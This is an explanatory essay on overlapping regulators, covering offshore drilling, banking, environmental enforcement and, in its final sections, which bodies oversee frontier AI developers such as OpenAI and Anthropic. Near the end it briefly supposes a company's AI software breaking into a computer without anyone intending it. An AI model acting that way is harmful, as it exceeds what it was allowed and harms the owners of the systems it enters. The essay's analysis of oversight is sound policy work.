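On April 20, 2010, gas burst from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven workers. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the government's pursuit of revenue had weakened safety regulation for decades. Since 1991, the Interior Department had considered making operators run formal safety management systems. The industry opposed the requirement, and the department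 imposed it only after the blowout. The department's inspector general had also found that some inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts and trips from companies they regulated.

The commission pointed to the agency's mixed motives, but also to engineers and inspectors who had too little training and too few resources and who were approving wells in ever deeper water under rules written for shallower water. The revenue the agency collected could have paid for better inspectors, but Congress set its budget and did not fund them. The conflict of duties therefore extended beyond the agency to the politicians who relied on the income.

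Britain had run into the same problem earlier. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. The Department of Energy was then responsible for both promoting oil production and regulating offshore safety. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the government make the HSE responsible for offshore safety, and it did so the next year.

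The Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service within 18 months of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. One office took over royalties, one bureau took over leasing, and another took over safety inspections. The people who inspect rigs no longer had revenue targets. Companies also now needed approval from two bureaus, the leasing bureau for an exploration plan and the safety bureau for a permit to drill.

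## What is gained and lost when agencies overlap?

Overlap between agencies is very common, though administrative reformers have usually regarded it as wasteful for a firm to answer to two agencies, as oil companies now do offshore. The average American law gives power to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of how agencies make policy together. Fifteen federal agencies have some part in food safety and twelve deal with exports, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell. The Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in the sea.

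### Landau's airliner

In 1969 the American political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in his essay *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate, and told Landau that all planes had such safety factors.

The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by adding spares. This is usually far cheaper than making every part perfect, according to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a blog post on military procurement. Defense Department officials under Robert McNamara instead looked for duplication, such as the Navy and the Air Force each building its own fighter aircraft, and tried to replace it with a single best solution. Landau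 thought this a false economy whenever nobody yet knew what the best solution was. He wrote, in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organisation reduced to the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors.

A second safety regulator is a backup. It may find a hazard that the first one missed, which would also reveal a gap in the first one's oversight.

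### The arithmetic of a second agency

Suppose two agencies have power over the same serious violations at the workplaces they cover, and each catches 60% of them. This figure is invented. The calculation assumes that a violation counts as caught if either agency finds it, and that neither agency works differently because the other is there.

If the agencies' mistakes are independent, a violation that the first one overlooks is no harder than any other for the second to find. The chance that both miss it is

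0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

so together they catch 84%.

Real agencies are unlikely to be fully independent. Their inspectors may have taken the same course or read the same company report, or they may all visit by day when the dangerous job is done at night. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both agencies always miss the same violations. If each agency misses a share m of the violations and the correlation is r, the share that both miss is

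m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.40 and r at 0.5, the share of violations that both agencies miss is 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28, so together they catch 72%. The second agency misses 70% of the violations that got past the first, instead of the 40% it would miss if r were 0, so it adds only 12 percentage points instead of 24.

Correlated mistakes are also the reason to prefer a second agency to a second visit from the first. Two visits by the same inspector would catch 84% too if her mistakes were independent, but an inspector who doesn't know in March that a chemical can explode won't know it in April either. The best partner for an agency is one that looks for different things. Two agencies that each catch 60% could together catch everything if they never missed the same things.

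Adding a second agency also increases the number of wrongful citations. If each agency wrongly cites 5% of compliant firms, and these mistakes are independent, nearly 10% of those firms will receive at least one wrongful citation.

### Agencies that rely on each other

A spare hydraulic line works equally well whether or not the main line is there, but officials may not work equally well when another agency shares their task. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, pointed out that earlier theories took agencies' actions as given, and so left out both competition and the temptation to let another agency do the work. In his model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies then choose their own policies or levels of effort, and their goals may differ from the principal's.

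Suppose that each of the two agencies relies on the other and catches only 35% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225

and together they catch about 58%, slightly fewer than one diligent agency would catch alone. Taxpayers are now paying for two agencies and getting less than they got from one. But reliance has to be severe to do this much damage, because two independent agencies still beat one as long as each catches more than about 37%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, each has to catch about 48%.

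A simple example, much cruder than Ting's model, shows why two sensible agencies might slacken this much. Suppose an agency can catch 60% of violations if it is diligent and 35% if it is slack, and that it cares only whether somebody catches each violation. Diligence adds 25 percentage points when the agency works alone. With a slack partner, it adds about 16 points, because the extra effort matters only for the 65% of violations that the partner misses. With a diligent partner, it adds 10. If the agency thinks diligence is worthwhile only for a gain of more than 20 points, it will be diligent when it works alone but slack when it has a partner. Two such agencies will together catch 58%, slightly less than one would alone.

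The conclusion changes if each agency gets credit only for the violations it finds itself. Diligence is then worth 25 points whatever the partner does, so both agencies keep working. But officials who compete for credit may issue many trivial citations, as OSHA's first inspectors did. Still, a legislature is likely to get more from overlap if it can tell which agency found each violation.

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Scott Sagan, 2004) makes a similar argument about guards. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could increase the risk, because guards may leave the watching to one another and managers who feel better protected may take more chances. Each new guard is also one more person who might help a thief from the inside.

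Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance, and thought this mattered for almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety task. But he noted that a larger force also allows a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone with the material. Regulators can do something similar by giving two agencies a single task that neither can finish without the other. Britain's joint authority for major accident hazards comes close, since both agencies have to examine the same safety report.

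### Hazards that nobody owns

Several agencies may have power over a hazard that none of them deals with, as happened with the ammonium nitrate in West, Texas. The legal scholar William Buzbee called this problem the regulatory commons, after the shared pasture that no single farmer has a reason to maintain. An agency that takes on a new hazard has to pay for staff and face the industry's anger, but if it does nothing, it can point to several others that might have acted. Citizens who want something done may not know which agency to press.

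American finance also has too many regulators for some firms and too few for others. According to *A Brief History of Regulations Regarding Financial Markets in the United States*, about a dozen federal agencies, hundreds of state agencies and numerous industry associations share the work. Most financial firms report to several of them, but some report to few or, at times, none.

A single catch rate like the 60% above hides such gaps. An agency may find almost every missing machine guard and almost no dangerous dust, and a second agency with the same strengths would mostly find the same missing guards again. So the number of agencies with power over a factory is a poor guide to whether any of them measures its dust.

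### Capture and conflicting goals

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, made a different case for having several regulators. They modelled self-interested regulators who may strike private bargains with the firm they oversee. A regulator who sees only a plant's dust samples can offer the firm less by keeping quiet than one who knows everything about the plant. That regulator also does not know what the others have found. Dividing the tasks and means of monitoring can therefore work as a commitment against capture.

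This result depends on Laffont and Martimort's assumption that regulators make only "safe" offers, meaning ones the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. It may not hold if regulators risk offers that only some firms would accept.

Landau wanted agencies to duplicate work, while Laffont and Martimort want to divide it, and a system that does one may not do the other. If one agency handles a plant's dust and another its machines, neither has full knowledge of the plant to trade for favors, but no second agency checks either hazard. Division also gives little protection against this trading when both agencies depend on the same politicians for their budgets.

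An agency's own goals may also conflict. The legal scholar Eric Biber has argued that agencies with conflicting goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and interfere with more measurable ones. This fits the Minerals Management Service, which could count its royalties but not the blowouts it had prevented. Giving the neglected goal to a separate agency protects it, but the two agencies then have to work together. Biber (2012) describes the choice between combining decisions and splitting them up as a basic and permanent problem.

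*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) analyses this choice with a formal model, prompted by the reorganisations that followed the Gulf oil spill and the American housing crash. In the model, competing missions blur an agency's priorities and harm its work, but one agency can still do better than two if the tasks behind the missions need coordination. In offshore drilling, for example, the choice of which areas to lease affects how deep, and therefore how dangerous, the wells will be. A single agency can consider the danger before it leases an area, while a separate safety bureau depends on the leasing bureau to consult it.

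### Four ways to coordinate

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that merging agencies will not solve the problems of overlap, partly because a merged agency still has boundaries with all the others. They don't oppose all fragmentation. In *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, they identify the cases where fragmentation causes trouble and compare the tools for managing it. ACUS later recommended reforms covering joint rules, agreements between agencies and duties to consult.

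Lawmakers can require an agency to consult another before it acts. Under the Endangered Species Act, for instance, a federal agency must consult the government's wildlife experts before it approves a project that may harm a protected species. Consultation brings in knowledge that the deciding agency lacks, and it exposes disagreements while the plan can still change. But unless the law also gives the advice some force, the agency can disregard it. The duty also applies only when an agency proposes to act, so it doesn't help with a hazard that every agency ignores.

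Agencies can also sign an agreement, often called a memorandum of understanding, to divide up the work or share data. They can do this quickly and without asking Congress. In the arithmetic above, an agreement that assigns each hazard to one agency gives up the chance of catching 84% of violations, but each agency then knows which hazards are its own and has no excuse for catching only 35%. Agreements cannot create legal powers, and a new agency head can let one lapse. A badly drafted agreement can also create a gap, as when OSHA left some hazards on inspected vessels to the Coast Guard, which had no rule on them.

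Joint rules work best for preventing inconsistent demands. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency was about to limit greenhouse gases from cars, while the road safety agency already set fuel economy standards. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on the fuel it burns, so manufacturers could have faced two different limits on nearly the same thing. The agencies wrote their standards together instead. Joint rulemaking is slow, though, because each agency must stay within its own statute, and neither can easily change its half later without reopening the other's.

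The fourth tool is an order to coordinate, from the president or Congress. A president can order agencies to meet, set deadlines and settle their disputes, as Obama did after the explosion in West, Texas. He cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld, and he will eventually turn to other matters. Congress can require coordination by law, which lasts longer, but Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that such laws may blur who is accountable and weaken the president's control over the agencies. Agencies start most joint policymaking without an order from either.

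All four tools may weaken the protection that Landau valued, because agencies that share data, forms and rules also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose coordination raises the catch rate of each of two agencies from 60% to 65% but raises the correlation between their mistakes from 0 to 0.5. Together they now catch 76% instead of 84%, and each would need a catch rate of about 75% to make up the difference. Agencies that already use the same sources lose much less by coordinating, and agencies that know nothing of each other's files may gain a great deal. One compromise is for agencies to share the facts about a site, such as what it stores, but judge the danger separately.

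### What overlap costs firms

Firms often complain about answering to several regulators, but until recently nobody had measured the cost across the economy. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) did so in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, using the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of its rules, proposals and notices. They used software to sort the text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics by grouping words that tend to appear together. For each topic and year, they calculated each agency's share of the words and subtracted the sum of the squared shares from 1.

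Suppose the Securities and Exchange Commission writes 100 words on a topic and the Federal Reserve writes 1,900. Their shares are 0.05 and 0.95, and the topic's fragmentation is

1 − (0.05² + 0.95²) = 1 − 0.905 = 0.095

The score would be 0.5 if two agencies had written equal amounts, and it approaches 1 with many agencies. Nuclear materials scored about 0.39 and freedom of information about 0.95.

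They then used the same software to measure what share of each listed company's annual report dealt with each topic. A firm that devotes 60% of its report to a topic scoring 0.9 and 40% to one scoring 0.4 has a fragmentation score of 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. Banks had some of the highest scores and hospital companies some of the lowest. The average score fell from about 0.85 to 0.75 over the period, according to LeBow College of Business' *Regulators and Gatekeepers*, a summary from Lowry's university.

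The study compared each firm with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year. It also allowed for the volume of regulation and the number of subjects a firm's business touches. The table shows what followed when a firm's score rose by 0.027, or one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation).

| Outcome in the following year | Change |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs relative to assets | up 3.8% of a standard deviation |
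| Productivity | down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Profit relative to assets | down 4.7% to 5.0% of a standard deviation |
| Sales growth | 4.2% slower |
| Growth in assets | 5.7% slower |

These effects are small compared with the ordinary differences between firms, but they are not trivial in dollars. The estimated extra overhead is about one cent a year per dollar of assets, or roughly $10 million for a company with $1 billion in assets. Firms also hired more people, presumably in part to deal with the regulators. Fewer competitors went public in their industries, and more existing ones left. The departing firms were mostly small, according to the 2025 version of the paper, which covers 60,573 company-years (Kalmenovitz et al., 2025).

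The study attributes the costs more to inconsistent rules than to duplicated ones. It found lower costs for firms that deal mainly with topics on which agencies usually publish documents together, and agencies that write together are unlikely to contradict each other. But the estimated effect on overhead fell only from 0.545 to 0.432, about a fifth. If joint publication does remove contradictions, most of the extra overhead must come from something else, such as filling in two forms where one would do. The test is crude, and agencies that write a rule together may still enforce it differently.

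Redundancy among government bodies can also raise compliance costs, as Xiong, Wang and colleagues found for contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*. Split oversight can also burden investors. Some American banks file their accounts with a bank regulator instead of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fragmented Securities Regulation* reports that the separate filing systems make the documents costlier to search and leave some investors less informed than others.

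None of this proves that fragmentation causes the losses. Kalmenovitz and his colleagues looked for a sudden change in fragmentation to use as a natural experiment, but found none large enough. The results disappeared when they matched firms to topics at random, which makes a statistical accident unlikely.

A later study by Iftekhar Hasan and others tried to use the 2016 presidential election as a sudden change in regulatory fragmentation. *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms with more fragmented regulation were about 21.7% less likely to become takeover targets, and that those with the most fragmented regulation became more likely to be targeted after the Trump administration set out to cut red tape. But the administration also cut the rules themselves, so it is hard to attribute the increase to fragmentation alone. Kalmenovitz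 and his colleagues also found that fragmentation rose after the election on some subjects, including endangered species and energy conservation.

Agencies may create some of the overlap themselves. The 2025 version of the study found that federal officials had a better chance of promotion when their agency moved into subjects outside its core expertise. Agencies can expand in this way and still leave work to one another. Officials may well compete to write rules on a prominent subject while leaving the dull job of inspecting warehouses to another agency.

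These studies measure what overlap costs companies, but not whether it prevents injuries. Some of the cost to firms may be a benefit to the public. Firms could have gained from having several regulators by winning over the most pliable one or following the weakest rules, but the losses suggest that most did not. Firms with more fragmented regulation also spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they could not tell which agency to lobby. The 2022 paper concludes that companies do better with fewer regulators partly because fewer regulators are easier to capture. If so, some of the lost profits reflect the protection against capture that Laffont and Martimort predicted.

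## What happens when agencies with different styles oversee one firm?

Harmon Industries, a manufacturer in Missouri, found during a routine audit that it had been disposing of waste improperly. It told the state's environmental agency, which required a thorough investigation but imposed no fine. The EPA then sought a penalty over the same waste, originally $2.7 million, according to the law firm Venable (1999). Federal courts blocked the penalty after years of litigation.

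*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes firms, including Coors in a well-known Colorado case, that faced large fines for problems they had found themselves and that regulators might never have detected. In the Coors case, the state had used a cooperative style and the EPA a deterrence-based one. Either style might have worked alone, but together they gave other companies a reason to keep quiet about their own problems. This hurts cooperative agencies most, because they rely on what firms and their staff choose to tell them.

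### When it pays to admit a problem

Suppose the manager of the packaging plant suspects that her crew is breathing too much paper dust. She could ask a cooperative agency for help, which would be worth 2 to the plant, in thousands of dollars. But a second, punitive agency might learn of the problem from the first and fine the plant 10. If the chance of this is p, admitting the problem is worth, on average,

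2 − 10p

If nobody would otherwise discover the dust, the plant loses nothing by staying silent. The manager therefore admits the problem only if 2 − 10p is more than zero, that is, if p is below 20%. Above that, she stays silent and neither agency learns about the dust. The cooperative agency can do little about this by being friendlier. If the chance of passing on the information were 50%, its help would have to be worth more than 5 for her to admit the problem.

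The result changes if the punitive agency might find the dust by itself. Let s be the chance that it does, and suppose that a plant that admits the problem fixes it at once, so the punitive agency can then hear of it only from the first agency. Silence now costs 10s on average, and the manager admits the problem if

2 − 10p > −10s

or p < 0.2 + s. If the punitive agency would find 30% of hidden problems, the manager will speak up as long as the chance of passing on is below 50%. If the agency also doubles the fine for problems that a firm has hidden, the limit rises to 80%.

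This assumes that an admission protects the plant from discovery. Some violations leave traces that an inspector can find after the firm has stopped, such as chemicals in the soil or old dust readings on file. If the punitive agency is just as likely to find the problem after an admission, speaking up no longer removes the risk of discovery, and it adds to the risk of a fine only where the agency would not have found the problem anyway. The limit is then 0.2/(1 − s), or about 29% when s is 30%.

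Agencies can also reduce fines for problems that firms report. If the fine in the example is 2.5 for a plant that came forward, the manager admits the problem even if she thinks there is a 75% chance that it will be passed on and no chance that it will be discovered otherwise. Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* describes a similar policy that the EPA adopted in 1995. It reduces or drops civil penalties for violations that a firm finds through a documented self-audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days. Plants were more likely to use the policy if they had recently had an inspection or enforcement action, which fits the role of detection in the example.

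*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators moved enforcement away from firms that reported their own violations, and that the firms that also committed to policing themselves improved their compliance. These firms may already have been trying to improve, but even then a self-report would help an agency decide which firms to trust.

Sharing information between agencies, as auditors urged after the explosion in West, Texas, can therefore have a drawback, because it raises p for a firm that volunteers a problem. Agencies can avoid much of the conflict by sharing the information that every firm must report by law, such as its stock of chemicals, and protecting what a firm discloses voluntarily.

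### Separating advice and investigation from punishment

OSHA's free consultation service began in 1974 and gives priority to small employers in hazardous industries, according to OSHA (1999). Claims Journal's *Revisiting OSHA's Role* reports that states run the service and OSHA provides 90% of the money. OSHA's regulation *Relationship to enforcement* requires the service to have its own managers. Consultants may not give inspectors the names of employers who ask for help, or the files from their visits, for use in enforcement. An employer who is later inspected need not tell the inspector about the consultant's visit.

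However, the consultant can report the case to OSHA if the employer fails to remove an imminent danger or correct a serious hazard. OSHA can also obtain the consultant's report if it independently has reason to believe that the employer left a serious hazard uncorrected, recreated it or lied to the programme. In the example, p is close to zero for an employer who fixes the problem and much higher for one who doesn't. This resembles the enforcement pyramid, except that a different agency carries out the later steps.

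A consultation also gives only limited protection from inspectors. A visit in progress normally postpones a routine inspection, but the consultant has to stop if OSHA is about to investigate a death, a complaint or an imminent danger. The consultant's advice does not bind OSHA, which can still cite the employer for an unguarded machine the consultant missed. A British council, by contrast, can be blocked from taking action that conflicts with a primary authority's advice. An employer who shows the inspector the consultant's report and is following it in good faith may get the minimum penalty for the hazards it lists.

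American aviation separates the roles more completely. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents after a 1974 crash exposed poor sharing of information. Within months it handed the job of receiving reports to the space agency, NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines. The FAA did this because it expected people to report more if the regulator did not know who they were, according to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

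A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it to NASA. NASA returns the strip of the form with the pilot's name, deletes anything that could identify the people or parties involved, and publishes findings. It also passes on urgent warnings with the identities removed. The FAA has promised not to ask for the original reports and says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The drawback is that the FAA cannot use a report to act against a particular airline, even when the report suggests that the airline is at fault.

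This protection does not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA forwards with the names attached. Crime reports go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes.

The FAA may also learn of the runway incident from an air traffic controller. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. The system deals with both risks in the example because the report does not reach the regulator, and a pilot who has filed one is better off if the regulator finds out anyway.

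Accident investigators need people to talk after the harm has happened, when the threat of punishment is greatest. The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board can recommend changes but cannot punish anyone. Federal law also keeps their conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators can say what went wrong without deciding who pays.

The protection covers the boards' conclusions much more than the facts they collect. The NTSB publishes much of its evidence, and the FAA can bring its own case over the same crash. If a crash looks deliberate, criminal investigators take over. So a witness cannot assume that an interview is safe because the investigator has no power to impose penalties.

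### Two examiners for the same bank

The best evidence on agencies with different styles comes from American banking. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, state and federal agencies have taken turns examining most of these banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare state and federal examiners from 1996 to 2010.

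Comparing banks under different regulators would be misleading, because a bank can choose its charter and may pick the regulator it expects to be easier. Under the rotation, federal and state examiners take turns visiting the same bank on a set schedule, so federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive in a bad year for the bank. Researchers who study safety inspectors have almost never had a comparison this good.

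Each examination ends with a CAMELS rating from 1, the best, to 5. The rating covers six subjects, including the bank's capital, the quality of its loans and its management. Both kinds of examiner use the same scale, but they differ in how they raise and lower banks' ratings.

| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
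| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The average rating worsened by about 0.07 of a point at a first federal examination and recovered by about 0.05 at the state examination that followed. These changes look small because most examinations leave the rating unchanged, but the effect of switching from a state to a federal examiner was about a third of the usual standard deviation of a bank's rating. The gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

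Banks also held more capital, acknowledged more bad loans and reported lower profits while a federal agency was in charge, though their lending did not slow. These effects were modest. Some banks started to adjust their accounts in the two quarters before the federal examiners were due. A strict agency can evidently influence a firm while a lenient one is in charge, but some of these adjustments may have been cosmetic.

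The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, where banks repaid less of the bailout money they received in the financial crisis, and where the FDIC had to sell troubled banks' assets at steeper discounts. A bank with a gap one standard deviation larger in its past ratings was 40% more likely to later become a "problem bank", rated 4 or 5.

Agarwal and colleagues think that lenient state examiners delayed corrections that would have helped. But federal examiners may just have noticed trouble sooner at banks that would have run into difficulty whoever examined them. That would still reflect badly on the state examiners, but it wouldn't show that their leniency caused the trouble. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in their 2013 draft that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, then changed this to "may adversely impact" in the version published in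 the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014.

State examiners seem to have been lenient partly to protect the local economy. The gap was about 50% wider when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher. Similarly, state safety inspectors found fewer violations in hard times. States that spent more on training had smaller gaps. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were tougher, so the evidence did not support the suspicion that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job.

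### A strict agency in reserve

American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that many people in banking believed rotation combined the strengths of both regulators. The theory of cooperation partly supports this view, because a bank that fears the next examiner may tell a lenient one more.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this by studying what happened when rotation began. Before then, state and federal agencies had overseen these banks at the same time. Over the eight quarters after the change, compared with the eight before, state banks' ratings improved and the share of bad loans they reported fell, relative to similar banks whose oversight had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the banks should have been about as candid as before, because they dealt with both the friendly and the strict regulator in both periods, but that supervision became more lenient.

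This is good evidence that taking turns weakened the stricter agency. It is weaker evidence about candour, because the study did not measure candour and included no banks that answered only to a friendly regulator. State and federal examiners had also been sharing their results since the 1980s, so a bank that confided in its state examiner could expect the federal one to hear of it. p was therefore probably high, and the friendly examiner could offer little confidentiality.

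Environmental law provides a more direct test of the threat. In most American environmental programmes, states enforce federal law, but the EPA can bring its own case if it thinks a state has been too soft, as it did against Harmon, a practice called overfiling. According to The Environmental Forum (2017), William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA twice, said that states could not do their job without "a gorilla in the closet", meaning the EPA.

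In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in the Harmon case that the EPA could not overfile (bring its own case after a state had acted) under the main hazardous waste law. The ruling removed that threat in the seven states under the court, though courts elsewhere disagreed with it. *The Federal Enforcement Threat* (Cecot, 2021) found that affected states with Republican governors became more likely to settle for less than the penalty they had first proposed. Some estimates also showed that these states collected less per case. Other signs that a state preferred mild enforcement did not predict a consistent change, so the evidence is only suggestive. It also concerns how hard states punished firms, not how much firms polluted or disclosed to the states.

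Still, overfiling was rare even before the ruling, so any effect must have come mostly from the possibility of it. Miles (2020), in *Overfiling and Under-Enforcement*, argues that the EPA should overfile more often to stop states from attracting polluters with weak enforcement. *EPA Overfiling After Harmon Industries v. Browner* sets out the usual objections, which are that firms pay twice for one violation, cannot rely on a settlement with the state, and have less reason to audit themselves.

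Both sides have a point, because a second agency can affect either number in the disclosure example. It makes cooperation easier if it raises s, the chance that a silent firm gets caught, and harder if it raises p, the chance that an honest firm gets fined. A strict agency that goes after firms that hide problems or ignore advice gives the cooperative agency the threat it needs. The EPA used that threat against Harmon, a firm that had come forward and reached an agreement.

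If the strict agency were bound by every settlement another agency made, a firm could escape it by reporting to the most forgiving agency. The district court in Harmon's case left the EPA able to take back a state's whole programme, but that step is so drastic that a state could safely assume the EPA wouldn't take it over one lenient settlement.

How much protection firms should get for disclosing violations is partly an empirical question. Several American states passed laws that kept firms' environmental audits confidential or gave firms immunity for violations they reported. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Confidentiality and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently by encouraging firms to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased pollution, because firms that no longer feared penalties had less reason to prevent it.

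## Who oversees a frontier AI developer today?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, answers to California's workplace safety agency for the condition of its offices, like any employer in the state. No American agency licenses it to train AI models, and Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. As of December 2026, its models are subject to a few state laws, which have only partly taken effect, and to European law. Federal bodies oversee the models with OpenAI's consent or under powers Congress wrote for other purposes, and private evaluators examine them when OpenAI lets them in. Harmon Industries faced two regulators that could each punish it for the same waste. OpenAI deals with many more bodies than Harmon did, but few can demand a document, and even fewer can order it to stop an activity.

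### A testing centre that needs permission

The federal body with the most technical knowledge of frontier models is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It tests new models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as finding weaknesses in software. President Biden's administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

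CAISI sees OpenAI's models before release under a voluntary agreement. It cannot fine a company, delay a release or require a company to hand over a model. The White House considered going further in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for a public release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which such models could be released only once they had been "proven safe", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The order that Trump issued in June instead created a voluntary programme through which companies can give the government early access to their models.

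CAISI has struggled to keep even this role. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later it deleted the notice at the White House's request, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report that relies partly on unnamed sources. The centre was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. Some officials wanted to route the testing through the National Security Agency, while others thought only CAISI had the right staff and the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. The centre has about 30 employees. Gold puts its annual budget at under $15 million, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

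In the same story, two former officials who asked not to be named say that CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or tone down CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Two anonymous accounts are weak evidence of how the arrangement works in practice. There is stronger evidence that CAISSI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its test results, and that members of Congress began asking why in August.

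A testing centre that answers to a White House intent on beating China could face the same kind of pressure that the Minerals Management Service faced over oil revenue. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has while the results stay unpublished.

### Powers that Congress wrote for other purposes

The government can block a release. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026, that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. The Commerce Department administers such controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Gold reports that the directive forced Anthropic to pull both models. This may be because a company can rarely check the citizenship of all its users. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its most advanced model only to government-approved partners. Both companies objected,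 and eventually released their models widely.

Like the broadcasting regulator in Ayres and Braithwaite's example, Commerce has a drastic sanction and nothing milder, but it has shown that it will use that sanction. An export control limits who may use a finished model, though, so it has little bearing on a dangerous test inside the company.

The Defense Department can put pressure on a developer through procurement. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not remove guardrails that kept the military from using its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later ruled against the designation, though a related case was still pending when Gold wrote. The dispute shows that procurement pressure can be used against safety as well as for it.

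The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has the broadest power to demand information. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. To enforce it, the FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which compel a company to produce documents and testimony. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. Instead, it normally obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company later violates the order.

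The FTC has often treated a broken public promise as deception, especially over privacy. A developer that ignored its own published safety framework might face an FTC case even if no safety law applied. That would be a new use of the FTC's authority over deception, and the developer could reply that its framework was a plan and not a promise to customers.

The Justice Department can prosecute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would have trouble applying it to a company whose software broke into a computer without anybody at the company intending it to.

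On November 5, 2026, the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. One of its jobs is to "deconflict" cases, which means keeping two offices from interfering with each other on the same matter. According to the National Law Review's summary of the October 13 memorandum behind the task force, prosecutors should notify it, when it asks, before they open an investigation involving AI and again before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to give the task force a veto, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the extra step to slow investigations and give companies' counsel another office in which to argue their case.

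The task force works to prevent conflicts only within the Justice Department, so it does nothing to keep an FTC inquiry and a state lawsuit from interfering with each other. It organises prosecutions and also advises on legislation to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It takes over the work of an earlier task force, which the department formed under a December 2025 executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. A state attorney general who wanted the department's help against OpenAI might find it challenging the law on which the case is based.

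### The Super Intelligence Force and the Accord

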